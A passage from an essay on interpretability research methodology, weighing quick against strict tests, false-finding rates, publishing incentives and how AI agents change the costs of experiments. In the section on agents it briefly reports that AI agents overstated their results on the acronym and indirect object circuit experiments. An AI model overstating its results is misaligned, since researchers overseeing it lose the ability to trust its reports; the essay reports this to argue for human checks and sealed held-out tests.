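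The estimate of 1.2 false findings holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the four false hypotheses that would pass the strict test are also among the 24 that pass the quick one, running both tests would leave four false findings. The strict test alone would leave the same number but take about twice as long.

A flaw shared by both tests can do much more damage. Suppose all 24 false hypotheses passed the quick test because the subject came first in every sentence, and the strict test only adds more sentences of the same kind and better statistics. All 24 would pass again. The group would have worked another 420 days and lost about two true findings, and 60 per cent of its results would still be false. A strict test therefore has to differ from the quick one in more than size, for example by using another person's prompts, another method or another model.

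### Delay and false leads

The strict stage takes an extra 420 days and removes about 23 false findings, so it saves time overall if each one would have wasted more than about 18 days of other researchers' work. A false finding wastes no time if nobody reads it, but it could easily waste months if several groups build on it, as when researchers kept using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit.

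Researchers have described incentives that help false leads last. Søgaard and colleagues discuss flag-planting, or rushing to publish first. A flawed study that is the first of its kind is easier to publish than a corrected version of an existing study, so the field rewards the group that made the mistake. Nanda similarly complains that properly testing an existing claim that rests on shaky evidence can seem less exciting than making a new one, although it may be more useful.

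Strictness has drawbacks for other people too. They learn of a true finding later if it takes ten days to test, and reviewing plans in advance takes reviewers' time. The sceptic in the dialogue points out that language researchers get results much faster than doctors running a trial, so early advice saves them less. His opponent replies that experiments on large models are becoming expensive, so catching a bad plan early is becoming more useful.

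A group can avoid some of this delay by sharing all 42 hypotheses after the quick test, with a note that more than half are probably false. Other researchers can then start work 420 days sooner and run strict tests on the hypotheses they care about. This works only if people who cite the hypotheses repeat the warning, and researchers sometimes cited Anthropic's informal notes without the warnings those notes carried.

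### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now write and run many of these experiments, which changes the time estimates in the model. Suppose agents reduce the time people spend on quick tests to almost nothing and propose 1,000 hypotheses instead of 100. Agents are probably less selective than an experienced researcher, so suppose that only 50 of the hypotheses are true. The quick test would pass 45 true hypotheses and 285 false ones, so 86 per cent of those that passed would be false. People would need 3,300 days to test all 330 strictly.

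The group would do better to use some of the cheap computing for a stricter first test. Agents could routinely run every analysis on random networks and held-out prompts. If this cut the share of false hypotheses that pass from 30 to 10 per cent, only 140 hypotheses would need strict testing, and the work would fall to 1,400 days. Quick tests could then include controls, which weakens the argument that controls slow down exploration, at least for controls that an agent can run unsupervised.

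Agents could also do the strict tests, but a flaw is then more likely to affect both the fast and the strict tests. If one model proposes the hypothesis, writes the prompts, codes the test and interprets the result, a single blind spot can affect every step. AI agents have already overstated their results on the acronym and indirect object circuits. A person still has to check the tests, and ideally a different model would write the prompts.

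Putting research advice in a coding agent's instructions may help somewhat. One reader who commented on *How I Think About My Research Process* had done this with advice like Nanda's. With the revised instructions, his agent could complete a variation on a published experiment from a short request and a link to the code. He hadn't yet measured how much the advice contributed.

Agents make it easier to keep exploration separate from the final test. Hofman and colleagues describe shared competitions in which the organisers keep the test answers secret so that competitors can't fit their models to them. A researcher can do the same with an agent by storing the held-out prompts where it can't read them and allowing it one submission. She can't forget a promising result herself, but she can give the final test to a new agent that has seen the written hypothesis and none of the exploration.
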